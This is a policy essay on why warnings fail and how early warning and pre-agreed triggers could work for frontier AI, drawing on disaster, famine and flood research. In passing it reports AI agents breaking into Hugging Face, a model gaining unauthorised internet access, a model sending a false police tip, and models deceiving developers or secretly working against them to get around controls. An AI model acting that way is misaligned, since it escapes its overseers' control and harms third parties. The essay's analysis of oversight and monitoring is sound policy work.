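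People then judge the threat, mainly by what it could do to them personally, such as injury, damage or lost work. They are more likely to take a precaution if they think it works and is useful for other purposes too. Studies have found that cost and effort have only small effects on this decision, perhaps because researchers have mostly studied cheap precautions. People also judge who has expertise, who is honest and whose job it is to protect them. Those who consider safety their own responsibility prepare more for earthquakes and tornadoes.

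The decision itself involves five questions. The examples in the last two columns are illustrative.

| Question | A household warned of a flood | A hospital network warned that an AI model can break into software |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threat real? | Is the river rising? | Can the model do this? |
| Does it threaten us? | Will the water reach our street? | Do we run the affected software? |
| What could we do? | Drive away or go upstairs | Patch the software or disconnect it |
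| Which is best? | Is the road still safe? | Would patching interrupt treatment? |
| Must we do it now? | Can we wait until morning? | Can it wait until the weekend? |

Someone who can't answer a question with a clear yes or no looks for more information, then returns to the question. Lindell and Perry warn that ambiguity can keep people searching until it is too late to finish protecting themselves. Suppose a flood will arrive in five hours and a family needs two hours to drive out. If each of the five questions takes 40 minutes of phone calls and news, the family will spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on them, leaving only 1 hour and 40 minutes to drive. If the warning had answered two of the questions, the family would have had three hours to drive.

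Searching is reasonable when there is time, but people often misjudge how much time they have. Many hurricane evacuees wait until the last minute and fail to allow for bad weather and heavy traffic. Others decide to leave but can't, because they lack a car, a safe route or a place to go. Families separated during a sudden disaster seldom evacuate until they have found each other or agreed where to meet.

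Few people follow every step in order, and a very credible source can get people to leave at once without explaining why. Lindell and Perry also concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves. In some studies, people who saw a greater risk were no better prepared. The model is therefore more useful for finding what a warning leaves out than for predicting how many people will obey it.

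### What a complete warning contains

Researchers call this searching and checking "milling". *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) found that longer phone alerts made people less inclined to mill. The same six researchers had published detailed figures in a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014). They showed people different versions of an alert and asked how they would respond. The figures below are the shares of participants who scored high on each measure.

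| Alert | Would mill | Understood, believed and could decide | Felt personally at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 54% | 33% | 38% |
| Reworded, 90 characters | 52% | 44% | 59% |
| Reworded, 140 characters | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Reworded, 1,380 characters | 29% | 80% | 66% |

Lengthening the message from 90 to 140 characters made almost no difference to milling. The longest version probably did better because it had room to explain the danger and exactly what to do. In another of the experiments, 46% of participants scored high on milling after a complete short message, compared with 66% when the message left out what to do. In *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, a study of 273 students, Sutton, Fischer and Wood (2021) found that adding instructions to an automated tornado warning improved the students' understanding, helped them decide, and made them more confident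 that they could protect themselves.

These experiments measured intentions in imaginary emergencies, but Bean and colleagues surveyed people after a real flood in Boulder, Colorado. People whose messages had more information about when the flood would arrive started avoiding flood areas sooner. More than a quarter of the people who received a phone alert thought it was not meant for them. How frightened people felt was unrelated to how long they delayed, so a more alarming tone may not speed up the response.

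The professional emergency managers in the study still preferred 140 characters, because they thought the public would not read more. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) had reviewed the research and found no evidence that a warning can be too long to hold people's attention. Their review predates smartphones, but the later experiments support it.

Mileti and Peek list five things that a complete warning covers:

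- **The hazard.** It explains how the danger causes harm. People who know that radioactive material is drifting through the air can work out that they should close the car windows.
- **The location.** It names the places at risk and the places that are safe, so that people who are safe don't block the roads.
- **What to do.** It gives details, because some people may think "evacuate" means going out to the front yard.
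- **The time.** It gives a deadline for acting.
- **The source.** It names who is warning, ideally a mix of officials, scientists and well-known organisations.

People also want to know the reason for an instruction and are most likely to follow it if the reason makes sense to them. Contradictory messages can lead to too much action as well as too little. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

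### Panic is rare

Officials sometimes withhold a warning because they fear panic. Mileti and Peek found that people panic only in very unusual conditions, such as a closed room with an obvious deadly threat and an exit that not everyone can reach in time. Lindell and Perry agree that panic is rare, and attribute poor responses to a lack of information more often than to faulty thinking. Withholding information therefore tends to cause the delay that officials should worry about.

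A bank run comes closer to those unusual conditions, since the last people to withdraw their money may not get it, so officials may have a reason to warn banks privately before they warn the public. Officials have no similar reason to keep a warning from hospitals or software maintainers, because one hospital that patches its servers does not stop another from doing the same.

### Does a model of households fit institutions?

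Institutions face the same five questions but split them among different people. In a household, the person who believes the warning can usually start packing. In a hospital network, a security analyst judges whether the threat is real, technicians know which software is in use, doctors know which machines they can't do without, and a manager has to approve the cost. Any of them can ask for more information before answering. Governments also look for more information. *Warning without response*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, reports that decision-makers usually demand more data and certainty before acting on a risk of conflict, and that existing crises leave them less able to respond to a risk that still seems abstract.

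In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a study of intelligence failures, Betts (1978) argued that leaders often dismiss correct warnings. He blamed the leaders' psychology more than analysts' failure to spot the evidence. In May 1973, Israeli commanders thought an attack fairly likely, but none came. That October, the chief of staff, David Elazar, correctly expected war, but because of the earlier mistake he had lost the credibility to persuade his colleagues.

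Dismissing warnings can also look like good judgement for years. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and boasted of being wrong only twice, presumably about the world wars. By the cost-loss rule, he was probably a terrible forecaster, because those two misses mattered far more than all his correct denials.

Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, and his colleagues place more of the responsibility on the people who warn. *Worse, Not Better?* (Brante, de Franco and colleagues, 2011), which builds on the team's *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010), argues that inquiries look for early signs of a conflict but seldom check whether anyone turned them into a warning, or whether a decision-maker received and understood it. According to Duck of Minerva's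 *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011), the team concluded that valid warnings emerged in Rwanda only once the conflict was already escalating, although the 1994 genocide there is often cited as a case of ignored warnings.

Even a clear and credible warning has to compete for attention and money. Brante and colleagues note that early warnings are often vague about when the harm will come, which makes it easy to postpone acting on them. They also describe a timing problem that households rarely have, which is that measures often work best before politicians can win support for them.

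Both accounts can be right, because a warning can fail at more than one stage. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) therefore assesses the analysis, the communication and the decision-makers' reception separately. The 2011 famine in Somalia is a good case for studying reception because the analysis was strong and donors received many warnings.

### The Somalia famine of 2011

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, began warning of trouble almost a year ahead. The dates come mainly from the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) and FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). PreventionWeb's *Aid policy* and DFAT's *The Australian response*, an Australian government evaluation, cover when the money and aid arrived.

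| Date | Warning | Funding and relief |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET forecasts poor rains | No substantial increase |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET warns specifically of famine | No substantial increase |
| July 2011 | The United Nations declares a famine | Substantial funding begins |
| Later | | Large-scale relief begins |

Donors did not respond substantially until about 11 months after the first warning and four months after the specific one. The famine killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five, according to Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). Around half of the deaths occurred before the famine was declared, according to Oxfam's *Drought in Africa*.

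A chart in Chatham House's *Managing Famine Risk* includes a warning that famine was possible if the April to June rains failed. A donor could reasonably have waited to see whether it rained. But food aid from abroad often takes months to arrive, so by the time the rains had failed, it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

Donors had other reasons to hesitate. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the affected area and had expelled many aid agencies. American counter-terrorism law exposed agencies to prosecution if the group took some of their aid. The US government eased those rules only in August 2011, after the declaration. Chatham House concluded that donor governments had put foreign policy and domestic politics above humanitarian need. Oxfam and Save the Children blamed a six-month delay in large-scale aid on a culture of risk aversion, according to Scoop's *Failure To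 Respond To Early Signs Of Famine Cost Lives*.

After 2011, the region's leaders promised to end drought emergencies by 2022, and donors said they would act earlier next time. When the next severe drought came, Oxfam and Save the Children's *Dangerous delay 2* judged the response once again too small and too late, despite better warnings.

### Who is responsible, who gets the blame and who pays

Governments seem to gain little politically from preventing a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

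Those results come from one country's presidential elections, and voters may not notice preparedness spending. But research on famine supports a similar view. According to GSDRC, a research service on international development, Chatham House concluded that governments will act early only if they expect a political reward for acting and a penalty for failing to.

A hospital director has a similar incentive to delay. If patching takes a scanner out of use for a day, doctors complain that day, but nobody thanks the director for preventing a break-in. Responding causes certain, immediate disruption for a benefit that comes later and is hard to see.

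Blame for an earlier false alarm can add to the delay. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, notes that when Covid-19 appeared, many people remembered accusations that Britain had overreacted to the mild swine flu of 2009. He recommends making clear who is responsible for acting on a warning, or for deciding not to. Otherwise each agency can assume another will act, much as some households leave earthquake safety to the government.

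An institution responsible for responding to a danger can do little without the legal authority to act. The federal agencies that waited for White House permission to use Mythos Preview already knew about the danger, so an earlier warning would not have helped them.

### A vague notice rewritten

This invented notice is typical of general advice about AI risks: "Advances in AI may significantly increase cyber threats. Organisations should review their security and remain vigilant." It answers none of the five questions. A complete warning to a hospital network might look like the following example, in which the software, organisations and figures are also invented.

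> This is a warning from the national cyber-defence agency and the hospitals' security network, sent at 10:00 on 9 March. An AI model has found a flaw in Tamarisk, the program that stores your scans. An intruder could use it to lock the scans or copy patient records. Our testers confirmed the flaw yesterday. The repair came out this morning, and criminals can learn how to attack by studying it. We think there is about a one in three chance that attacks will begin within a week. You are at risk if you run Tamarisk 7 or earlier. If you run Tamarisk 8, you don't need to do anything. By 18:00 today, disconnect Tamarisk from the internet. Doctors inside the hospital will still be able to open scans. By 18:00 on 12 March, install update 7.4, starting with emergency departments. Each server will be out of use for about two hours, so move urgent scans to another one first. If you cannot update in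 time, keep Tamarisk disconnected and call us. To check that this message is genuine, call the number on your membership card. We will write again at 10:00 on 11 March, even if nothing has changed.

This message is a little over 1,000 characters long, shorter than the longest alert that Bean and colleagues tested. Technicians will probably want to check the message, so it gives them an easy way to confirm it. It also separates a step that a technician can take the same day from one that needs planning with doctors.

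Such a message is possible only when someone has found a particular flaw. If people know only that a new model is good at breaking into software, they can't yet name the programs at risk. An agency could still ask hospitals to list every system connected to the internet and test their backups by a given date. An AI developer would also need help from the agency and the hospitals to write the message, because it doesn't know details such as which hospitals use the program and what happens when a server stops.

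### When the developer gives the warning

Unlike a weather service, which gains nothing from saying that a storm is strong, an AI developer may gain a great deal from saying that its model is powerful. The developer is also the main expert on the model and, at first, often the only source of evidence about it.

Critics say that developers' warnings about their own models are marketing, as some did with GPT-2. A warning advertises the model and makes the company look responsible. The Mythos Preview announcement named famous partners, as a product launch might. Developers can expect the same suspicion from officials. Meyer observes that officials hear many warnings, usually tied to requests for money, and learn to look for what the person giving each one stands to gain.

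A company's warning can serve its interests and still be true. Epoch AI's comparison of test scores and the NSA's reported experience both supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding the model, which is an expensive way to advertise. But the loss was limited, because two months later Anthropic released a related model with safeguards, and the earlier publicity may have helped sell it. The danger was real, but security specialists pointed out in June that Anthropic's models were not the only ones with these skills.

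A possible motive to exaggerate should make officials discount a warning, not ignore it. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. An impartial tester would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. After a warning from that tester, the chance of danger is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

A developer that also warns about half of its harmless models is much less informative. After its warning, the chance is

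(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = about 17%

That is still more than three times the 5% threshold in the earlier flood example. If the impartial tester then confirms the danger, the chance rises to about 64%, provided the tester's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's.

A developer's interests can also give it reason to stay silent, especially since the export controls of June 2026. Officials who discount a developer's warnings should also discount its reassurances, such as Anthropic's assurance that the Fable 5 jailbreak posed minimal risk.

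Brante and colleagues point out that a source doesn't have to be neutral to be believed. Decision-makers who know a source's views well can correct for its bias. So if a developer kept a public record of its past warnings, including the ones that proved wrong, its next warning would be easier to judge.

Mileti and Peek explain that a nuclear plant's staff detect the problem, but state, city or county officials usually decide whether to warn the public. This arrangement uses the experts' knowledge without relying on them to give the warning. For AI, a government agency could check the developer's evidence and then decide whether to warn. The check takes time, but much of it can happen before the announcement, as it did with Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography.

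## Actions agreed before the warning comes

Even after a complete warning from a trusted source, the recipients have to decide what to do, find the money and settle who has the authority to act. They can do much of this months earlier, when nobody is in a hurry.

An agreement made in advance has four parts. The trigger is an observable condition, such as a river forecast above a given level, that calls for a specified action. A named person confirms that the condition holds and starts the action. Someone has already set aside money for the action, and the people who will carry it out have rehearsed it.

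The trigger and the named person shorten the issuance delay, because officials have already settled how much evidence is enough and who decides. At the Oroville Dam, managers were still discussing both points while the hillside eroded. The money and the rehearsal shorten the initiation delay. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, for example, held a simulation exercise for its typhoon plan in the Philippines (CERF, 2022). Plans also decay, and Anticipation Hub's *Closing the gap between planning and action* observes that funding often covers writing a plan or carrying it out, but not keeping it ready in between.

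### Money released by a forecast

Humanitarian aid usually arrives after a disaster, once agencies have found out who needs it and raised the money. In forecast-based funding, also called anticipatory action, a donor commits the money beforehand, and it is released when a forecast exceeds a set level. Anticipation Hub counts 146 activations in 54 countries in 2025.

The method works only if a reliable enough forecast arrives while there is still time to carry out the action. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) lists three remedies for when it doesn't: act faster, accept a less certain forecast, or improve the forecast. Suppose a flood forecast reaches 75% confidence three days ahead, but delivering cash takes five days. The agency could save two days by drawing up its list of recipients beforehand, or act on the less certain forecast available five days ahead.

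### The Bangladesh flood of July 2020

In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP) sent cash to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, most of them before the flood peaked where they lived. Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in *The Importance of Being Early?*.

The plan had two triggers. The first was a ten-day forecast giving a better than 50% chance of a flow that the river reaches about once in five years. It started only preparatory work, mainly phone calls to check who was eligible. The second was a five-day forecast of water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, and it released the money.

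| Date, July 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The first trigger starts the phone calls |
| 11 | The second trigger releases the money |
| 14 | More than half of the households are sent their cash |
| 17 | Forecast peak at the main river gauge |
| 22 | Most common date of the peak in the villages studied |
| 30 | Last payments |

The first payments therefore went out three days after the second trigger. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same UN fund reached households 100 days after the peak.

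Because WFP acted quickly, it had time to contract only one mobile payment company, bKash. It reached 38,000 households by phone but paid only 23,434, because those without a working bKash account got nothing. Pople and colleagues used the unpaid households as the comparison group in a phone survey of 9,038 households, conducted 10 to 12 weeks after the payments.

| Outcome | No cash | Cash |
|---|---|---|
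| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The effect in the last row is the largest but has the weakest evidence. It comes from a smaller survey, conducted five months after the payments, that relied on respondents' memory. By then, the two groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, although adults in the paid households were eating better.

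The study was not a randomised experiment. People with a working bKash account had slightly more schooling than their neighbours and may have differed in ways the survey missed. The money may also have acted partly as a warning, because only 60% of the unpaid households said they had received a warning. Most importantly, the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show that early cash is better than the same amount later. An earlier version, *The importance of being early*, stated in its abstract that acting one day earlier near the peak improved welfare. The 2026 version calls that result exploratory, because it is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

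### Early cash against later cash

In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same amount of cash either close to the flood peak or at least a month later. A few weeks after the flood, the early group ate slightly better (a food score 2.4% higher) and reported less depression and more satisfaction with life. These differences disappeared once the later group was paid, and they did not return.

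The Nepal result is weak evidence about acting before a flood, because the "early" cash began to arrive two days after the peak. The timing in Bangladesh is unclear because Christian and colleagues date the trigger to 4 July 2024 in one passage and 18 June in another. The first payments went out on 4 July, either less than a day or 16 days after the trigger.

Acting early can achieve more when it allows something that is impossible afterwards. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026), a review for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, describes families in north-east Nigeria who used $400 received before a flood to reinforce shelters and prepare to flee, although they ate no better than families paid after it. In Mongolia, $236 before an extreme winter helped poorer herders avoid large losses of animals. The size of each payment matters too. In Somalia, a single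 payment of $210 before a drought reduced livestock losses, but three monthly payments of $70 did not. Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact* reports that household goods given to 855 people before a storm in 2022 made no significant difference to their health or their losses.

Patching software is more like the herders' case than the food payments, because a patch prevents a break-in only if it is installed before the attack.

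### When the trigger fails

Typhoon Rai struck the Philippines in December 2021, three months after the UN had endorsed a plan for such storms. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, the storm strengthened so quickly that forecasts did not show the scale of the damage until it was too late, and the plan's trigger never released the money. Rai killed hundreds of people and damaged 1.9 million homes. Before Typhoon Man-yi in November 2024, the readiness trigger worked but the action trigger did not activate by the 72-hour deadline. The Centre reports that the agencies still used parts of the plan in their response.

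Malawi's drought insurance trigger failed because the model behind it was wrong. The government paid $5 million, according to ActionAid, to insure the 2015/16 season with African Risk Capacity, an insurer owned by African governments. Malawi declared an emergency in April 2016, but the insurer did not pay at first because its model estimated that few people were affected. VOA reports that the model was based on a slow-maturing maize that survived the drought, but most farmers had planted a faster-maturing kind that died. The insurer paid $8.1 million in January 2017, about nine months after the declaration.

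False activations may also be common, though the evidence here covers too few cases for a reliable rate. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers small plans run by national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Five had activated by June 2025, but the hazard came in only three cases, and in two of those the activation was too late for some of the planned help. Fast responses also take a long time to arrange. Most plans needed 6 to 12 months to develop, and approval took 205 days on average.

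### If-then commitments

The nearest equivalent in AI is the if-then commitment in a developer's safety framework. Such a promise can shorten issuance and initiation, since staff don't have to debate from scratch whether to respond. It also gives them a reason to build the safeguards early. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop the filters against biological and chemical misuse that it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI went further that December and began planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to a short Bloomberg report, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025). With that default, a developer doesn't have to wait for a conclusive test before it acts.

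OpenAI has promised to halt development if a model reaches its Critical level, but has left the safeguards to be designed during the halt. Fortune (2026) reported in July that outside experts thought a model might already have passed that level.

On 18 August, 11 days after pausing some internal work with its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework at the same time. SmarterX attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. The commitment may have made a pause easier to agree on, but OpenAI seems to have needed an incident as well.

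### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Critics of voluntary promises expect companies to rewrite them as the time to act approaches, and the history of Anthropic's policy gives some support to that view. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public safety goals that the company describes as nonbinding, and requires a risk report every three to six months.

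Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguity.** Quick biology tests could no longer settle whether the risk was low or high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Feasibility.** One company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

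The first reason is well supported, but it supports clearer triggers more than a weaker response. The third reason explains why the promise had become hard to keep. A promise to pause unless safeguards are ready matters most when the safeguards can't be ready, which is the situation Anthropic described. In the company's defence, a pause by one developer may let a less careful rival take the lead, and Anthropic announced the change openly.

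The timing still supports the critics' case. The revision took effect on the day Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. The old promise would probably not have stopped that model, since the policy had no formal cyber threshold. But less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that its revised threshold for AI research had been met. The policy also began to change more often. Its changelog lists four versions in the 29 months before the revision, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

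California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, makes it harder for developers to quietly rewrite their frameworks. A large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. If it breaks its published framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken a commitment before it applies, and the fine is small for a large developer. In a policy statement, OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, which would be harder for one company to rewrite.

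### Legal deadlines and what starts them

| Arrangement | What starts the clock | Limit | Status in December 2026 | Part of the lag it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 | Handover |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Handover |
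| EU AI Act, notification | The developer meets, or knows it will meet, the criterion of 10²⁵ training operations | Two weeks | In force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Handover |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use; signing is voluntary | Handover |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The developer plans a release | Access up to 30 days before release | In use; voluntary | Detection and handover |

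SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. The EU AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the EU Code sets the limit at 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

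Most of these deadlines start at an incident, and none starts when a developer finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Under SB 53, one kind of incident requires no injury: a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a model's new ability to break into software or design a pathogen is not an incident by itself.

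If all these rules had applied in early 2026, the discovery of Mythos Preview's hacking ability in late February would not have triggered any of the incident-reporting deadlines. The AI Act's notification would have come earlier, but it depends on how much computing a model takes to train, so officials would have learned that the model was large but not what it could do. The executive order would have helped more. If the announcement of 7 April had counted as the release, government testers could have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff. But that early-access period never starts for a model that a company doesn't plan to release.

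SB 53 comes closest to covering internal models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A finding made just after one summary could take almost three months to reach the office. Companies' own procedures leave a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the California and EU rules, covers models released to outsiders. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

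Legislators had a practical reason to tie reporting deadlines to incidents. A court can establish when a power cut or a death occurred, whereas experts may dispute for months whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Incident reports also help others prepare for a repeat. But they don't speed up detection, because the deadline starts only when the developer notices the incident, and a company that looks less carefully will have fewer deadlines to meet. The false police tip that Anthropic's model sent in July went unnoticed for two months, and even a 24-hour deadline could not have shortened that delay.

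### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

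The 35 seconds are implementation time, the last part of the lag. Suppose staff take two hours to notice that a model is misbehaving and an hour to decide to stop it. If stopping it used to take ten minutes, the new system shortens the response from 190 minutes to just under 181, about 5%. If an automatic monitor detects the problem within a minute and the person on duty is allowed to order a halt alone, the same system could stop the model within a few minutes. So the benefit depends mostly on the monitoring and on who is allowed to order a halt. A halt also can't undo what a model has already done or stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

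### Objections to acting on a trigger

People can game a trigger if they control the measurement. A developer could test less thoroughly, or stop improving its test methods when a score approaches the trigger level. The recipients in Bangladesh could hardly game theirs, because it used a river gauge and forecasts that they could not influence. AI triggers could likewise use results from outside testers. But a trigger that is hard to game may measure the danger poorly. The amount of computing a developer uses is fairly easy to check from invoices and electricity bills, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model can break into a bank.

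Fixed triggers also miss hazards that nobody foresaw. After unseasonal rain flooded western Nepal in October 2021, the organisations involved revised their trigger to take account of rain, according to the Anticipation Hub. One alternative is a committee that weighs each case. Thompson and Gibbins give the example of the Start Fund, whose members have released money ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in displacement in Costa Rica, events that may be impossible to model. But committees are slower and less consistent than fixed triggers, and their members can share the same biases.

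A plan can combine a fixed trigger with discretion by naming someone who may act before the trigger is met. Mozambique's Red Cross acted ahead of a cyclone whose forecast winds were slightly below its threshold, after consulting the national weather service and Météo-France, according to the Anticipation Hub. The plan has to establish beforehand who may override the trigger, or arguing about it will use up the time that acting early was meant to save. IFRC recommends that its guidance specify whether a plan can start without its formal trigger and who decides. Anthropic used similar discretion when it withheld Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require it to.

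Automatic action will sometimes be wrong, and how much that matters depends on the action. Cash sent before a flood that never comes still feeds poor families, as Pople and colleagues point out. Halting a research job by mistake wastes some computing time, and asking hospitals to test their backups is useful even if no attack follows. Withdrawing a public model takes a tool away from the people defending against attacks, as the directive of June 2026 did. A trigger can reasonably start the first three actions by itself, but for withdrawing a model it should only send the evidence to a named official who has a deadline for deciding.

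## An early-warning arrangement for frontier AI, worked through

Sending evidence to a named official helps only if someone has collected the evidence and the people who must act hear the result. In the United States, three groups could share this work. Outside evaluators working at each company would measure what its models can do. A small warning office would decide whether to issue an alert. Agencies that already have legal powers would decide whether to restrict a model. Evaluators have begun working at two companies, and the agencies exist, but there is no warning office yet.

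### Who measures, how often and with what access

The evaluators would run a quick automated test every month, and again before staff start using a new model. They would test a version of the model without safeguards, and repeat the test whenever the tools around the model improve. A result above the warning threshold would trigger a full test with expert attackers or laboratory trials. A new ability could grow unnoticed for much less time with monthly tests than with six-monthly ones.

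Testing a model shortly before release comes too late for dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), by the former head of CISA (2021 to 2025), adds that OpenAI took several days to realise its agents were responsible. By the time Hugging Face contained them, they had taken more than 17,000 actions. Evaluators therefore need to read records of models' actions as well as their test scores.

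Companies began to allow this kind of access in autumn 2026. An earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes most of their terms.

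| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | One training run at first |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months |
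| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, but critics say the company has not delivered it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to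 speak to other staff.

Free conversation with staff is very important for early warning, because an employee trying out a model may notice a new ability before any scheduled test reveals it. That is how Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

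The OpenAI assessments focus on whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work, so they might never measure how well a model can attack a bank or help design a pathogen. Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat broader, since the company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group. To provide early warning, each agreement would also need to require regular tests of dangerous abilities and oblige the assessors to phone the warning office within a day of a worrying result, without asking the company first.

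Good access can't make up for poor tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) recommended a larger survey and more early indicators of progress. The government is developing a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, according to Horizon. A secret test would be harder for developers to train for, but outsiders couldn't check its quality.

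The evaluators also need money from someone other than the developer. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August funding update, so charitable funding can support at least one such group. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would use federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work.

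### Who issues the warning

A developer can gain from exaggerating a danger or from hiding it, so it should not issue the alert. The agency that orders restrictions is also a poor choice. If the official who receives a finding can switch off the product, the company has a reason to report late or vaguely. The official may also hold back a warning until she has enough evidence to justify a restriction, and hospitals would lose weeks they could have spent patching.

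In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls for firewalls that stop officials from using shared information to punish a company, and for legal protection for companies that share in good faith. These measures would be only a partial remedy, because no government would promise to ignore a serious danger, and a developer would still know that bad news could cost it sales. Direct reports from evaluators help more, because the company can't keep a finding from the office by staying quiet.

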